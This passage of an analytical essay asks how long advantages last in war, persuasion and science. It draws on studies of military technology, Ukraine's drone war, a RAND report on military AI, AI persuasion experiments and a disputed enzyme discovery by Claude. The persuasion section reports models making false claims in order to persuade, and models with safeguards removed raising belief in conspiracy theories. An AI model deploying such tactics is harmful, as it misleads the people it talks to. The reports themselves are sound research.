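Biddle's commentary describes three replies in the journal *International Security* that gave different explanations. Daryl Press argued that either superior technology or skill would have been enough on its own. At Burqan, poorly equipped marines defeated an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi Al Batin, Press argued, Iraqi tanks got close enough to hit American ones but could not penetrate their armour. Thomas Keaney gave more credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts emphasised the coalition's better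 knowledge of where everyone was.

Biddle answers that the marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is usually easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between four and 11 hits at very short range and destroyed four American tanks. So the Iraqis there were poor shots, and American armour could be penetrated.

Biddle and Press disagree partly because Biddle is trying to explain why the coalition lost so few people, and Press why the victory was so one-sided. Biddle has the better case on losses, but Press's question is more relevant to whether a lead decides who wins. Neither answer is strong evidence about near-peers, because Iraq was far behind in both skill and technology.

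Biddle later developed the argument into a book, *Military Power*. According to the Ashbrook Center's review, *Transformation*, the book puts "force employment", or how armies use what they have, ahead of both technology and numerical superiority.

### Copying, countering and stealing

A rival can erode a lead by copying the new weapon, perhaps with the help of stolen designs, or by finding a countermeasure that makes it less useful. Gilli and Gilli (2019) point out in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that a countermeasure does not replace the weapon. Better air defences may stop an enemy's bombers, but a country that wants to bomb distant targets still needs its own bombers.

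Many scholars had assumed that copying was easy, because the follower avoids the cost of research and the leader's mistakes. Japan's navy, for example, relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905. By 1913 it had commissioned two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts.

Gilli and Gilli argue that weapons have since become much harder to copy because they are so much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 needed 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 needed 5.6 million. In a jet engine, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can stop the parts from working together.

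Much of the knowledge needed to solve such problems is tacit, meaning engineers learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. A spy can steal a blueprint for a turbine blade without learning why the first 50 attempts to make one failed. Making the blade also requires suitable machines, materials and suppliers.

Even a country that can build a weapon may not be able to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it requires and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Rich countries can copy an innovation that is merely expensive, but one that threatens established careers and routines spreads more slowly and can let a newcomer overtake the old leader. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, and few countries have ever operated large ones. Britain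 built the first true carriers, but the American and Japanese navies learned to use them better.

Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter designed to be hard to detect by radar. They judged in 2019 that China was still struggling to match it. According to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Robert Farley, another political scientist, objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but was ahead of every other country.

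Events since then support Farley's view more. China has built hundreds of its J-20 stealth fighter and fitted it with Chinese engines. It publicly showed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, in 2024, and two new tailless designs appeared in flight at the end of that year. These aircraft have not fought American ones, so China may still be behind in quality, but complexity appears only to have delayed its progress.

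### How long earlier leads lasted

The table shows how long three well-known leads lasted before a major rival had something comparable. For ships and aircraft, the dates are when they entered service.

| Lead | Began | Rival's equivalent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMS *Dreadnought* | December 1906 | German battleship *Nassau*, October 1909 | under 3 years |
| American atomic bomb | First test, July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years |
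| Stealth aircraft | F-117, 1983 | Chinese J-20, 2017 | about 34 years |

The British battleship *Dreadnought* was faster than earlier battleships and carried more heavy guns. It made every older battleship look obsolete, including Britain's own, so Germany had less of a lead to overcome once it could build the new type. Britain's lead in design lasted under three years, but Britain kept building more ships and stayed ahead in numbers throughout the war. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, it had 28 dreadnought battleships against Germany's 16. By the square law, that is an advantage of about three to one if the ships are equally good. Germany sank more ships in the battle but couldn't break British control of the North Sea.

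The Soviet Union closely copied the American atomic bomb, with help from spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs. Espionage shortened the work, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. The United States lost its monopoly but kept a large lead in numbers. By common estimates, it had more than 2,000 warheads in 1955, compared with about 200 for the Soviet Union, though even the smaller arsenal could already do enormous damage.

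Stealth took the longest to copy, but countermeasures arrived sooner. In 1999, Serbian forces shot down an F-117 with a Soviet missile system designed decades earlier. One loss does not make stealth useless, but Gilli and Gilli acknowledge in War on the Rocks, an online magazine, that better radar and signal processing have eroded some of the advantages of early stealth aircraft. The 34 years in the table also overstate the lead at the end, because the F-22 entered service in 2005, only 12 years before the J-20.

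Precision weapons spread differently. American forces used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam and made them famous in the 1991 Gulf War, when few other countries could have done the same on that scale. Cheap electronics and satellite navigation have since made similar accuracy available to much poorer forces. Horowitz calls the result "precise mass", meaning large numbers of inexpensive drones that can hit targets that once required costly missiles.

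### Adaptation in Ukraine

Leads have been much shorter in the war in Ukraine. The American Excalibur artillery shell steers by satellite signals. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that about 70% of these shells hit their targets when Ukraine first used them, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. Ukrainian assessments reported by *The Washington Post* describe a similar fall over several months. The decline may have taken longer than six weeks, but even several months is far shorter than the time it takes to develop a new shell.

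Small drones have gone through several such cycles. Jammers cut the radio link between drone and pilot, so pilots changed frequencies and the jammers had to cover more of them. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which gives a jammer no radio signal to block. Ukraine soon used them too. The cable can snag and limits the drone's range. Both armies responded to these drones with physical barriers such as nets over supply roads.

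Short leads can still add up to a lasting one. Suppose that a new weapon gives one side an advantage for L weeks, and that the same side introduces another every T weeks. The share of time it spends ahead is

share of time ahead = L/T, up to a maximum of 1

If each new weapon gives the leader an advantage for six weeks and a new one arrives every 24 weeks, the leader is ahead a quarter of the time. If a new one arrives every six weeks, the leader is always ahead, even though no single weapon works for long. If AI halves both the time to invent a weapon and the time to counter it, the leader is ahead for the same share of the time. That share rises only if AI speeds up invention more than it speeds up the enemy's response.

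The formula ignores the time needed to exploit an advantage. An army that can retake a village in six weeks may need a year to take a region. If both sides adapt faster, advances could become rarer, because each advantage would disappear before either side had fully used it.

### Whether a frozen front is a draw

A front where neither army can advance can look like a drawn chess game, except that people keep dying and both sides keep using up money and equipment.

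Suppose two armies each lose 1,000 soldiers a day. One replaces all of them, while the other recruits only 800 and takes the remaining 200 from a reserve of 100,000. The front may not move for 500 days, but then the second army starts to shrink. An observer on day 400 would see a stalemate, even though one side was steadily losing the war.

On the Western Front in the First World War, the line in France and Belgium moved little between late 1914 and early 1918, despite enormous battles. Germany then used up many of its best troops in a series of offensives, while American soldiers were arriving to reinforce the Allies. They had also learned to combine tanks, aircraft and artillery more effectively. Both exhaustion and new methods helped break the stalemate, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

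In war, unlike in chess, new methods can change the rules during the fighting. A chess fortress can hold forever, but a trench that holds against infantry for years can fail when tanks arrive. So near-equal skill can explain why a front is frozen now without making it likely to stay frozen.

A frozen front can still last long enough to determine the political outcome of a war. If neither side wants to fight for another year, they may accept a line that neither considers final. The result then depends partly on how much each side can bear to lose, which has no counterpart in a game between engines.

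### What a lead in AI might be worth

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, examines how AI could affect quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. It recommends that the US military use AI to support large numbers of weapons, deception, local initiative and cyber resilience.

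ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* summarises an example in which 300 excellent autonomous fighters face 950 simpler ones. Each of the better aircraft is nine times as effective as a simpler one. By the square law, the smaller force has a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the larger force has 950², or 902,500, so the larger force wins with about 304 aircraft left.

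RAND gets the ninefold advantage by comparing the Me 262, a German jet of the Second World War, with its propeller-driven American opponent, the P-51. It suggests that this is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can get against a sophisticated rival. AI makes large fleets cheaper because an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit or life support, and an air force can store it like a missile. RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter, so 950 of the robotic fighters would cost about as much as 202 J-20s.

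The example depends heavily on the square law, which historical tests have not established. Under the linear law, the 300 better aircraft would have a strength of 2,700 against 950 and would win with about 194 left. Real air combat could fall between the two laws, depending on how many aircraft can find and attack each other at once. The calculation is therefore good evidence only that quality may lose to numbers.

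Better AI also won't let an army see everything. According to ScienceBlog, RAND expects AI to help armies hide by coordinating decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. The searching army has to combine evidence from many sensors, and this problem is NP-hard, so no known method can guarantee a perfect solution quickly in every case. But the searching army may need only a good approximation, so this protects the hiding army less than it might seem. RAND also points to information the searching army lacks, which is a firmer limit, as it is in forecasting.

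RAND thinks AI could eventually help defenders more than attackers in cyber conflict by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it. But an AI system that guards a network would become a target too, and it might have hidden weaknesses like KataGo's.

Biddle's argument applies differently to AI than to a new gun or tank, because AI that helps commanders coordinate units and avoid mistakes would improve force employment, which he considers most important. A large lead in such AI could therefore matter a great deal. If one army used it to dig in its vehicles properly, keep its observers in contact and catch every failed report, and the other didn't, their positions might resemble those of the Americans and Iraqis in 1991. If both armies had such systems, neither would make many mistakes for the other's weapons to exploit, and numbers or endurance would count for more.

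How long the lead lasted would depend on what the rival needed to copy. A trained AI model is a file, and a rival that steals it can run it on suitable chips without the tacit knowledge used to build it, so espionage may work better against AI than against jet engines. Connecting the model to thousands of drones and persuading officers to change how they command takes longer than stealing it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts technological change as only one of four parts of a military revolution, along with new weapon systems, new ways of operating and changes in organisation.

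RAND similarly argues that the advantage may go to the side that manages the transition best rather than the one with the best algorithm. An army could therefore lose its lead in AI models within months but stay ahead for years because its rival was slow to reorganise. It could also invent the best systems and then be overtaken by others who learned to use them better, as Britain was with the aircraft carrier.

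## Persuasion: what happens when both sides argue well

Persuaders compete for someone else's agreement, whereas armies attack each other. Lawyers argue in front of a jury, and candidates campaign in front of voters. Chess has no equivalent of this audience, which may be stubborn, bored or absent.

Nearly all experiments on AI persuasion have tested one persuader at a time, so they don't measure how much of the effect remains after an equally able opponent replies. The audience's attention and prior beliefs limit how far a single persuader can move it. When an opponent replies, the result also depends on who gets heard and when.

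### A ceiling for single messages

The persuasiveness of AI-written political messages seemed to level off early. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten US political issues and tested them in an experiment with 25,982 Americans. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Persuasiveness grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, so a model ten times as large moved readers about 2.9 points further.

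Even those gains from larger models looked likely to stop. Hackenburg and colleagues also scored the messages on whether they were coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. After they adjusted for this score, model size had no clear effect on persuasion. The biggest models already scored the maximum, and some models with 7 to 13 billion parameters persuaded people about as well. No model clearly beat the researchers' own messages. Hackenburg and colleagues put the limit on persuasion at about 12 points, though training a model specifically to persuade might raise it.

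That ceiling applied to one format. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 issues with 19 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further in conversation than with a 200-word message. The table shows what else made the models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 points |
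| A newer GPT-4o, thought to be the same size as the old one | 3.5 points |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (openly available models) | 2.3 points |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 points |

The researchers used a second model to choose among replies. It had learned from about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. This method made a model small enough for a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, but it added only about 0.6 points for models that large companies had already refined. Having a larger model therefore gives little advantage here, and a rival may be able to copy a better method for little money.

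When a model made more checkable claims, it was usually more persuasive but less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

Lying doesn't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told a large model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a chatbot starts inventing claims when it runs out of accurate evidence. If he is right, the side with fewer good facts will start inventing claims sooner, which gives a capable opponent something to expose.

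### AI against trained persuaders

In 2026 AI systems were more persuasive than people who debate competitively or persuade for a living. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who had researched the issues, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. Each listener talked to one persuader per conversation and was not told whether it was a person or an AI system.

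On policy questions, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. They wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second. The human debaters replied more slowly and wrote less, so the researchers later made some AI systems write at a human pace. The researchers also gave some debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written.

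| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 points |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 points |

When restricted to a human pace, AI only tied with coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims explained less, and listeners mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

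Volume may not be the whole explanation. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Taking away its facts and counterarguments sharply weakened the effect, but halving the length of its replies did not detectably weaken it. However, the shorter conversations still contained about two-thirds as many claims, so this restriction was much milder than the one on the debaters' opponents.

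Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion could get people to donate money. They recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each listener a £1 bonus to keep or donate to that charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

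Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the canvassers nor Claude had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Acting against one's own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to the limit of persuasion. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, which is a narrower claim than this result tests. They had also criticised an earlier test in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate voluntarily.

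The same objection applies to a £1 bonus for Save the Children. Someone who gives 21 pence more to a children's charity has lost very little and may be glad to have done it. The literal prediction has therefore not been refuted, mainly because nobody has tested it rigorously with trained persuaders. A chatbot has beaten paid amateurs at steering quiz players towards wrong answers, which cost the players money. But the players thought they were choosing correctly, so they were tricked about their interests rather than persuaded to give them up.

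The broader idea behind the prediction has held up less well. If trained people were close to the limit of persuasion in text conversations, AI could not have beaten them by six points. The tie at human speed suggests that they may be close to the limit of what anyone can do with 55 words every minute and a half, but in practice an AI system doesn't have to write that slowly.

Winning an argument may also leave behaviour unchanged, so a skilled arguer can't assume that a changed opinion will lead to a vote or a payment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got people to act. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. In the donation experiment, Claude was told to focus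 on what a donation would achieve, because that approach had worked better for getting people to act.

### When the other side replies

Political scientists studied opposing arguments long before chatbots existed. In 2007 Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments with competing frames, which present an issue by emphasising one consideration over others. For example, someone who wants to allow an extremist group's rally can emphasise free speech, while an opponent emphasises public safety. Participants saw different combinations of strong and weak frames, sometimes from one side and sometimes from both.

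Strong frames on opposite sides tended to offset each other. A strong frame usually beat a weak one, and the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. Competition therefore changed the influence of framing without eliminating it. Equally capable AI systems may not offset each other if one has much better evidence for its side, as can happen with two equally good lawyers.

Evidence from real campaigns suggests a more severe limit. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American elections, most of which compared voters a campaign had contacted with similar voters it had not. Their best estimate was that contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact long before the election could change opinions when the effect was measured straight away, but the effect faded before the vote.

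Party loyalty explains much of that zero, so it may not mean that two skilled campaigns cancelled each other out. Kalla and Broockman found that persuasion did work in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels offer less guidance. The experiments also measured the effect of one more visit, letter or call while the rest of the campaign continued. An extra visit might achieve nothing in a race where withdrawing completely would be disastrous.

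In the AI experiment closest to a contest between equals, the arguments didn't cancel each other out. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of GPT-4o argue opposite sides of factual claims about COVID-19 in front of the same person. The 68 participants first judged whether a claim was true, then followed three rounds of debate and could ask questions. In other sessions, a single copy argued for a side chosen without regard to the truth.

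| Format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AI debaters | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate favoured the side with the truth, and accuracy rose from about 63%. It would have stayed there if the two debaters had neutralised each other. A lone adviser arguing for the truth against a participant's mistaken view succeeded 75% of the time, but one arguing for a falsehood against a correct view still succeeded 51% of the time. The presence of an opponent seems to have protected people from bad arguments, most clearly people who began with mainstream views about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also reports that debate helped human judges.

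The debaters in Rahman and colleagues' experiment had scientific sources to cite, and each claim had a known answer. Whether a government should spend more on defence or on pensions has no known answer, so a debate about that might end much closer to a tie.

### When equal efforts cancel

Opposing efforts are most likely to cancel when the same people hear both sides at about the same time and the two cases are equally strong. A simple calculation shows what happens when one side reaches more people. Suppose that each persuader can move a listener by e points, that A reaches a share a of the public and B reaches a share b, and that the effects add up. Average opinion then moves towards A by

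e × (a − b)

If e is 10, A reaches 60% of the public and B reaches 20%, opinion moves four points towards A. If better AI raises e to 15 for both sides, opinion moves six points. Equal progress in skill therefore increases the better-funded side's advantage, whereas in chess games that start balanced, greater accuracy makes a small advantage less likely to decide the result. Real effects won't add up so neatly, because people who already agree have less room to move.

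It is hard to reach many voters with a chatbot. Rand notes in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that a chatbot can persuade only people who engage with it, and that few voters outside a paid survey will spend a quarter of an hour discussing policy with one. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, was more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026) reports that the same research put the cost of persuading a voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 with traditional methods, but found traditional methods easier to expand. The lower cost of chatbots could therefore help a poor campaign catch up, or let a rich one buy more conversations.

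Timing also matters because persuasion fades. In the British experiments of 2025, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose A moves someone ten points, and a month later B, who is equally skilled, moves them ten points the other way. If 40% of A's effect is left by then, the person ends up six points closer to B than at the start. Chong and Druckman found a similar pattern in other experiments. Competing messages offset each other when people received them together, but when the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the latest one.

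People who had thought carefully about the early message were an exception and tended to keep the opinion they had formed. Speaking first is also better when the listener acts at once, because the reply comes too late if a donor has already paid or a voter has already posted a ballot.

Opposing efforts can also cancel out on average even if nobody hears both sides. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot supporting either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Chatbots that supported the candidate a person opposed moved that person by about two to four points out of 100 on average, while chatbots that supported the person's own candidate had little effect. If each campaign used such a chatbot on the other's supporters, both groups would become less partisan and the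 national average might hardly change. But if one campaign concentrated on closely contested districts and the other on safe ones, the first could gain far more seats by changing the same number of minds.

### Truth and the companies that supply the models

Arguing for the truth is an advantage only under some conditions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief by 13.6 points on average when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant, though very large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against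 the theory.

The researchers then told an ordinary version of GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting a conspiracy theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one remained at 11.0. With the same instructions, the model was more than twice as persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories because that side had better evidence. This advantage could be much smaller if both rivals are willing to make false claims.

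Costello and colleagues also tested a kind of reply. After the version without safeguards had raised belief in a theory, a second conversation corrected the false claims made in the first, and belief fell to nearly six points below where it had started. But the participants also learned that the first conversation had misled them. A rival persuader would have to convince them of that while its opponent denied it.

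Two campaigns that use the same AI model may still be unequal, because the model's developer decides what it will argue for. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, refused almost every request to promote a conspiracy theory. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides of a dispute depend on the best systems, the companies that build them could influence the result even when both sides have equal access.

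None of these experiments had two of the strongest current AI systems compete to persuade the same people about a disputed policy, with both systems free to choose their arguments and listeners free to leave. Rahman and colleagues used a model from 2024 and paid participants to hear both sides. It isn't known whether 37 claims from each side would offset each other, help listeners find the truth, or make them stop listening.

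Even if the two sides' arguments cancelled out exactly, the result would rarely be a draw, because the audience would keep its prior beliefs, and those are seldom evenly divided. If 55% of voters favoured a proposal before the campaign, it would still pass. To win, the side that starts behind needs to be more persuasive, reach more people or have better evidence.

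## Science and technology: competition on a moving frontier

A chess player can stop a better opponent from winning by defending well, but a scientist can't block a rival's discovery in the same way. If one laboratory correctly works out the shape of a protein, other laboratories can't make that finding false. They may be able to slow the work or limit its use by hiring away the laboratory's staff, buying up scarce equipment or patenting a method first.

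One side's discovery also need not be the other's loss. Two countries that both learn to make a vaccine are both better off, though two that learn to make a new weapon may not be. A result usually gives researchers new problems to work on. Once biologists could cut DNA at a chosen place, they could disable genes one at a time to learn what each does. Research therefore has no final position that rivals could share as a draw. Rivals can still stay level, but only if discoveries keep spreading between them or both keep making the same ones.

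### What narrows a lead and what preserves it

Publication narrows leads by sparing followers the failed attempts, a benefit that economists call a knowledge spillover. Suppose a leader's technology improves by a factor of g every year, and a rival can copy each advance d years later. Then

leader's technology ÷ rival's technology = g^d

If chips double in density every two years and copying takes one year, the leader's chips are always about 1.4 times as dense as the follower's. If AI sped up progress to a factor of ten a year and copying still took a year, the leader's chips would be ten times as dense.

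Rivals often reach the same result without copying. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and in 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of multiple discovery.

Slow experiments can also bring rivals closer. Suppose a project needs six months of experiments, plus six months of thinking for one team and 12 for its rival. The first team finishes six months earlier. If AI lets both teams think 100 times as fast, the first team finishes less than two days earlier, which leaves it little time to exploit the result. This assumes that the experiments take both teams six months. A team that chooses its experiments better may need fewer, and a team with more laboratories can run several at once.

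Leads last longer when rivals can't see the work or can't repeat it. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, are unusually secretive. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, cite historians who think this is because the work is expensive to do first but easy to imitate. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of structural biologists said they rarely or never circulate findings before journal publication. Leads last even after publication when repeating the work takes tacit skill, as it does with jet engines, or equipment that few rivals can afford.

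Accumulated data can protect a lead or help rivals catch up, depending on who has access. Journals require structural biologists to put their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold, which in late 2020 predicted protein shapes far better than any rival program. Within a year, an academic group with the same archive and an outline of DeepMind's method had come close to matching it. If one company had owned the archive, its lead would probably have lasted much longer.

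### Rising difficulty is not a ceiling

Leads would also disappear if discoveries ran out. The best-known evidence that they are becoming scarcer comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They treat progress as a product of two terms:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Chip density has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Over about 21 doublings, that is an average increase of roughly 14% per doubling.

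Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity had declined almost everywhere they looked. In a cautious calculation, they assumed that the cost of a researcher had risen by an extra percentage point a year, which makes the decline smaller. Productivity still fell by 5.8% a year for chips, 2.7% for American agriculture, between 5.2% and 8.9% for corn, and 4.1% for the US economy as a whole.

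Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark for research productivity. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds 3,500 if the chip started with 3,500, and a billion if it started with a billion. Productivity has soared when measured in transistors added per researcher. Felten and his readers had the same disagreement about chess ratings.

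Another objection is that researchers may exhaust one technology and then move to a new one, as engineers moved from steam engines to petrol engines. The figure for the whole economy partly accounts for this because it includes new industries, although official statistics may undervalue new products. Some of the extra research may also have served other goals, such as making chips use less power.

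Even if research does get harder at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimate, rivals need not become equal. Suppose research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), where A is the level of the technology and a larger β means that difficulty rises faster. If two rivals work separately and one always has k times as many researchers, the ratio between their technologies settles at

long-run lead = k^(1/β)

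The cautious calculation puts β at about 0.2 for chips and 2.5 for the US economy. With twice as many researchers, the larger rival would end up with a 32-fold lead in chips but a 32% lead in the economy as a whole. Real chipmakers learn from one another, so a 32-fold lead is unrealistic. Steeply rising difficulty shrinks the larger rival's lead without removing it, whereas a ceiling on progress would remove it.

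### What the runner-up gets

Scientists often believe that whoever publishes first takes nearly all the credit. Hill and Stein tested this belief using 1,611 races from 1999 to 2017 in which separate teams solved the same molecular structure. Each team deposited its result in the Protein Data Bank before a rival's became public. The archive hides new results for a few months, so neither team could copy the other at that stage.

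They also asked 822 structural biologists what they would expect if a competitor published first.

| | Scientists' estimate | Actual figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first after a team submits its paper | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that the beaten team still publishes | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost, compared with the winner | 59% | 21% |

A 21% loss of citations leaves the beaten team with 44% of the two papers' combined total, while a 59% loss would leave it with 29%. Most of the actual 21% loss came from publishing in a less prestigious journal. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was only 4%.

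Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34% fewer. When a well-known laboratory beat an obscure one, it got 65% of the citations, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%, less than the laboratory it beat.

These races are much less one-sided than races between trading firms, where the second order to arrive earns nothing. But they are a favourable case for the loser, who had finished the work. Citations also measure only credit, and a company that loses a race for a patent may lose the right to sell its invention. A government that wants a new material for its aircraft may not care about credit or patents, only about having the knowledge, and both teams in the races Hill and Stein studied ended up knowing the structure.

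Scientific rewards are still very unequal, because a few papers have far more influence than the rest. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Roberta Sinatra and colleagues modelled a paper's citations as a factor specific to the scientist multiplied by luck. That factor stays roughly constant through a career, and a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be any paper they publish.

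Because luck and the personal factor multiply, a modest advantage can produce many more breakthroughs. Suppose the natural logarithm of luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a breakthrough needs ten times the impact of an average scientist's typical paper. An average scientist then has about one breakthrough per 100 papers, and a scientist with twice the personal factor has about five. These numbers are invented, and the personal factor may include reputation and good equipment as well as ability. Still, a rival with somewhat better researchers could make most of the important discoveries, while the weaker side would make some by luck and read about others.

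### Who discovered the enzymes

A dispute in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to assign credit when AI systems do part of the work. Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new system of enzymes in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents spent 21 hours searching DNA data for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested the system could be a new way to edit genes, but nobody has yet shown what it does.

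Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent application. His group had not published its findings but had shared drafts and details with Claude while using it for writing and coding. He worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models.

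Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations and says its biologists can't see them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes there is no established evidence that the company used Mestre's work. Anthropic accepts that earlier researchers had identified the enzyme but claims credit for recognising the repeating pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had noticed the pattern more than a year earlier.

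If both accounts are true, this is an ordinary multiple discovery. The Copenhagen group probably knew first, Anthropic announced first, and Claude did much of the searching without being told the answer. If Mestre's suspicion is correct, Claude contributed much less. The public evidence doesn't show which is true. Mathematicians have raised a similar question about an OpenAI result.

Comparing four years with 21 hours is also misleading, because the Copenhagen group did much more than search a database. Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist would need weeks to months for this kind of analysis. Cutting that to 21 hours would still save a lot of time, and it could erode the lead of any group that relied on being the only one to have looked.

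Mestre is now ending his projects with Claude and moving to other models. A laboratory that uses a competitor's AI system has to trust that competitor with unpublished work. If scientists lose that trust, they may share less, and leads over rivals could last longer.

### Whether intelligence is the scarce ingredient

Finding out what the enzymes do will take laboratory experiments, and people disagree about how much a smarter researcher can speed up such work. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei discusses this in terms of the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much more someone achieves by being smarter when everything else stays the same. Slow experiments, missing data and legal restrictions can hold back a brilliant researcher, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots.

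Amodei nevertheless expects AI systems to find ways around many of these obstacles over time. He thinks they could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He argues in part that a small number of discoveries drive much of that progress and that the same people often make several of them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Sinatra's model includes a stable personal factor, which supports him, but it also gives luck a large role, which suggests that the number of attempts matters too.

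In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI finds it plausible that AI systems will improve very quickly once they automate AI research, but criticises forecasters for rarely working out how hard particular technologies are to build. It proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what machines they control, and then estimating how long they would need to build it.

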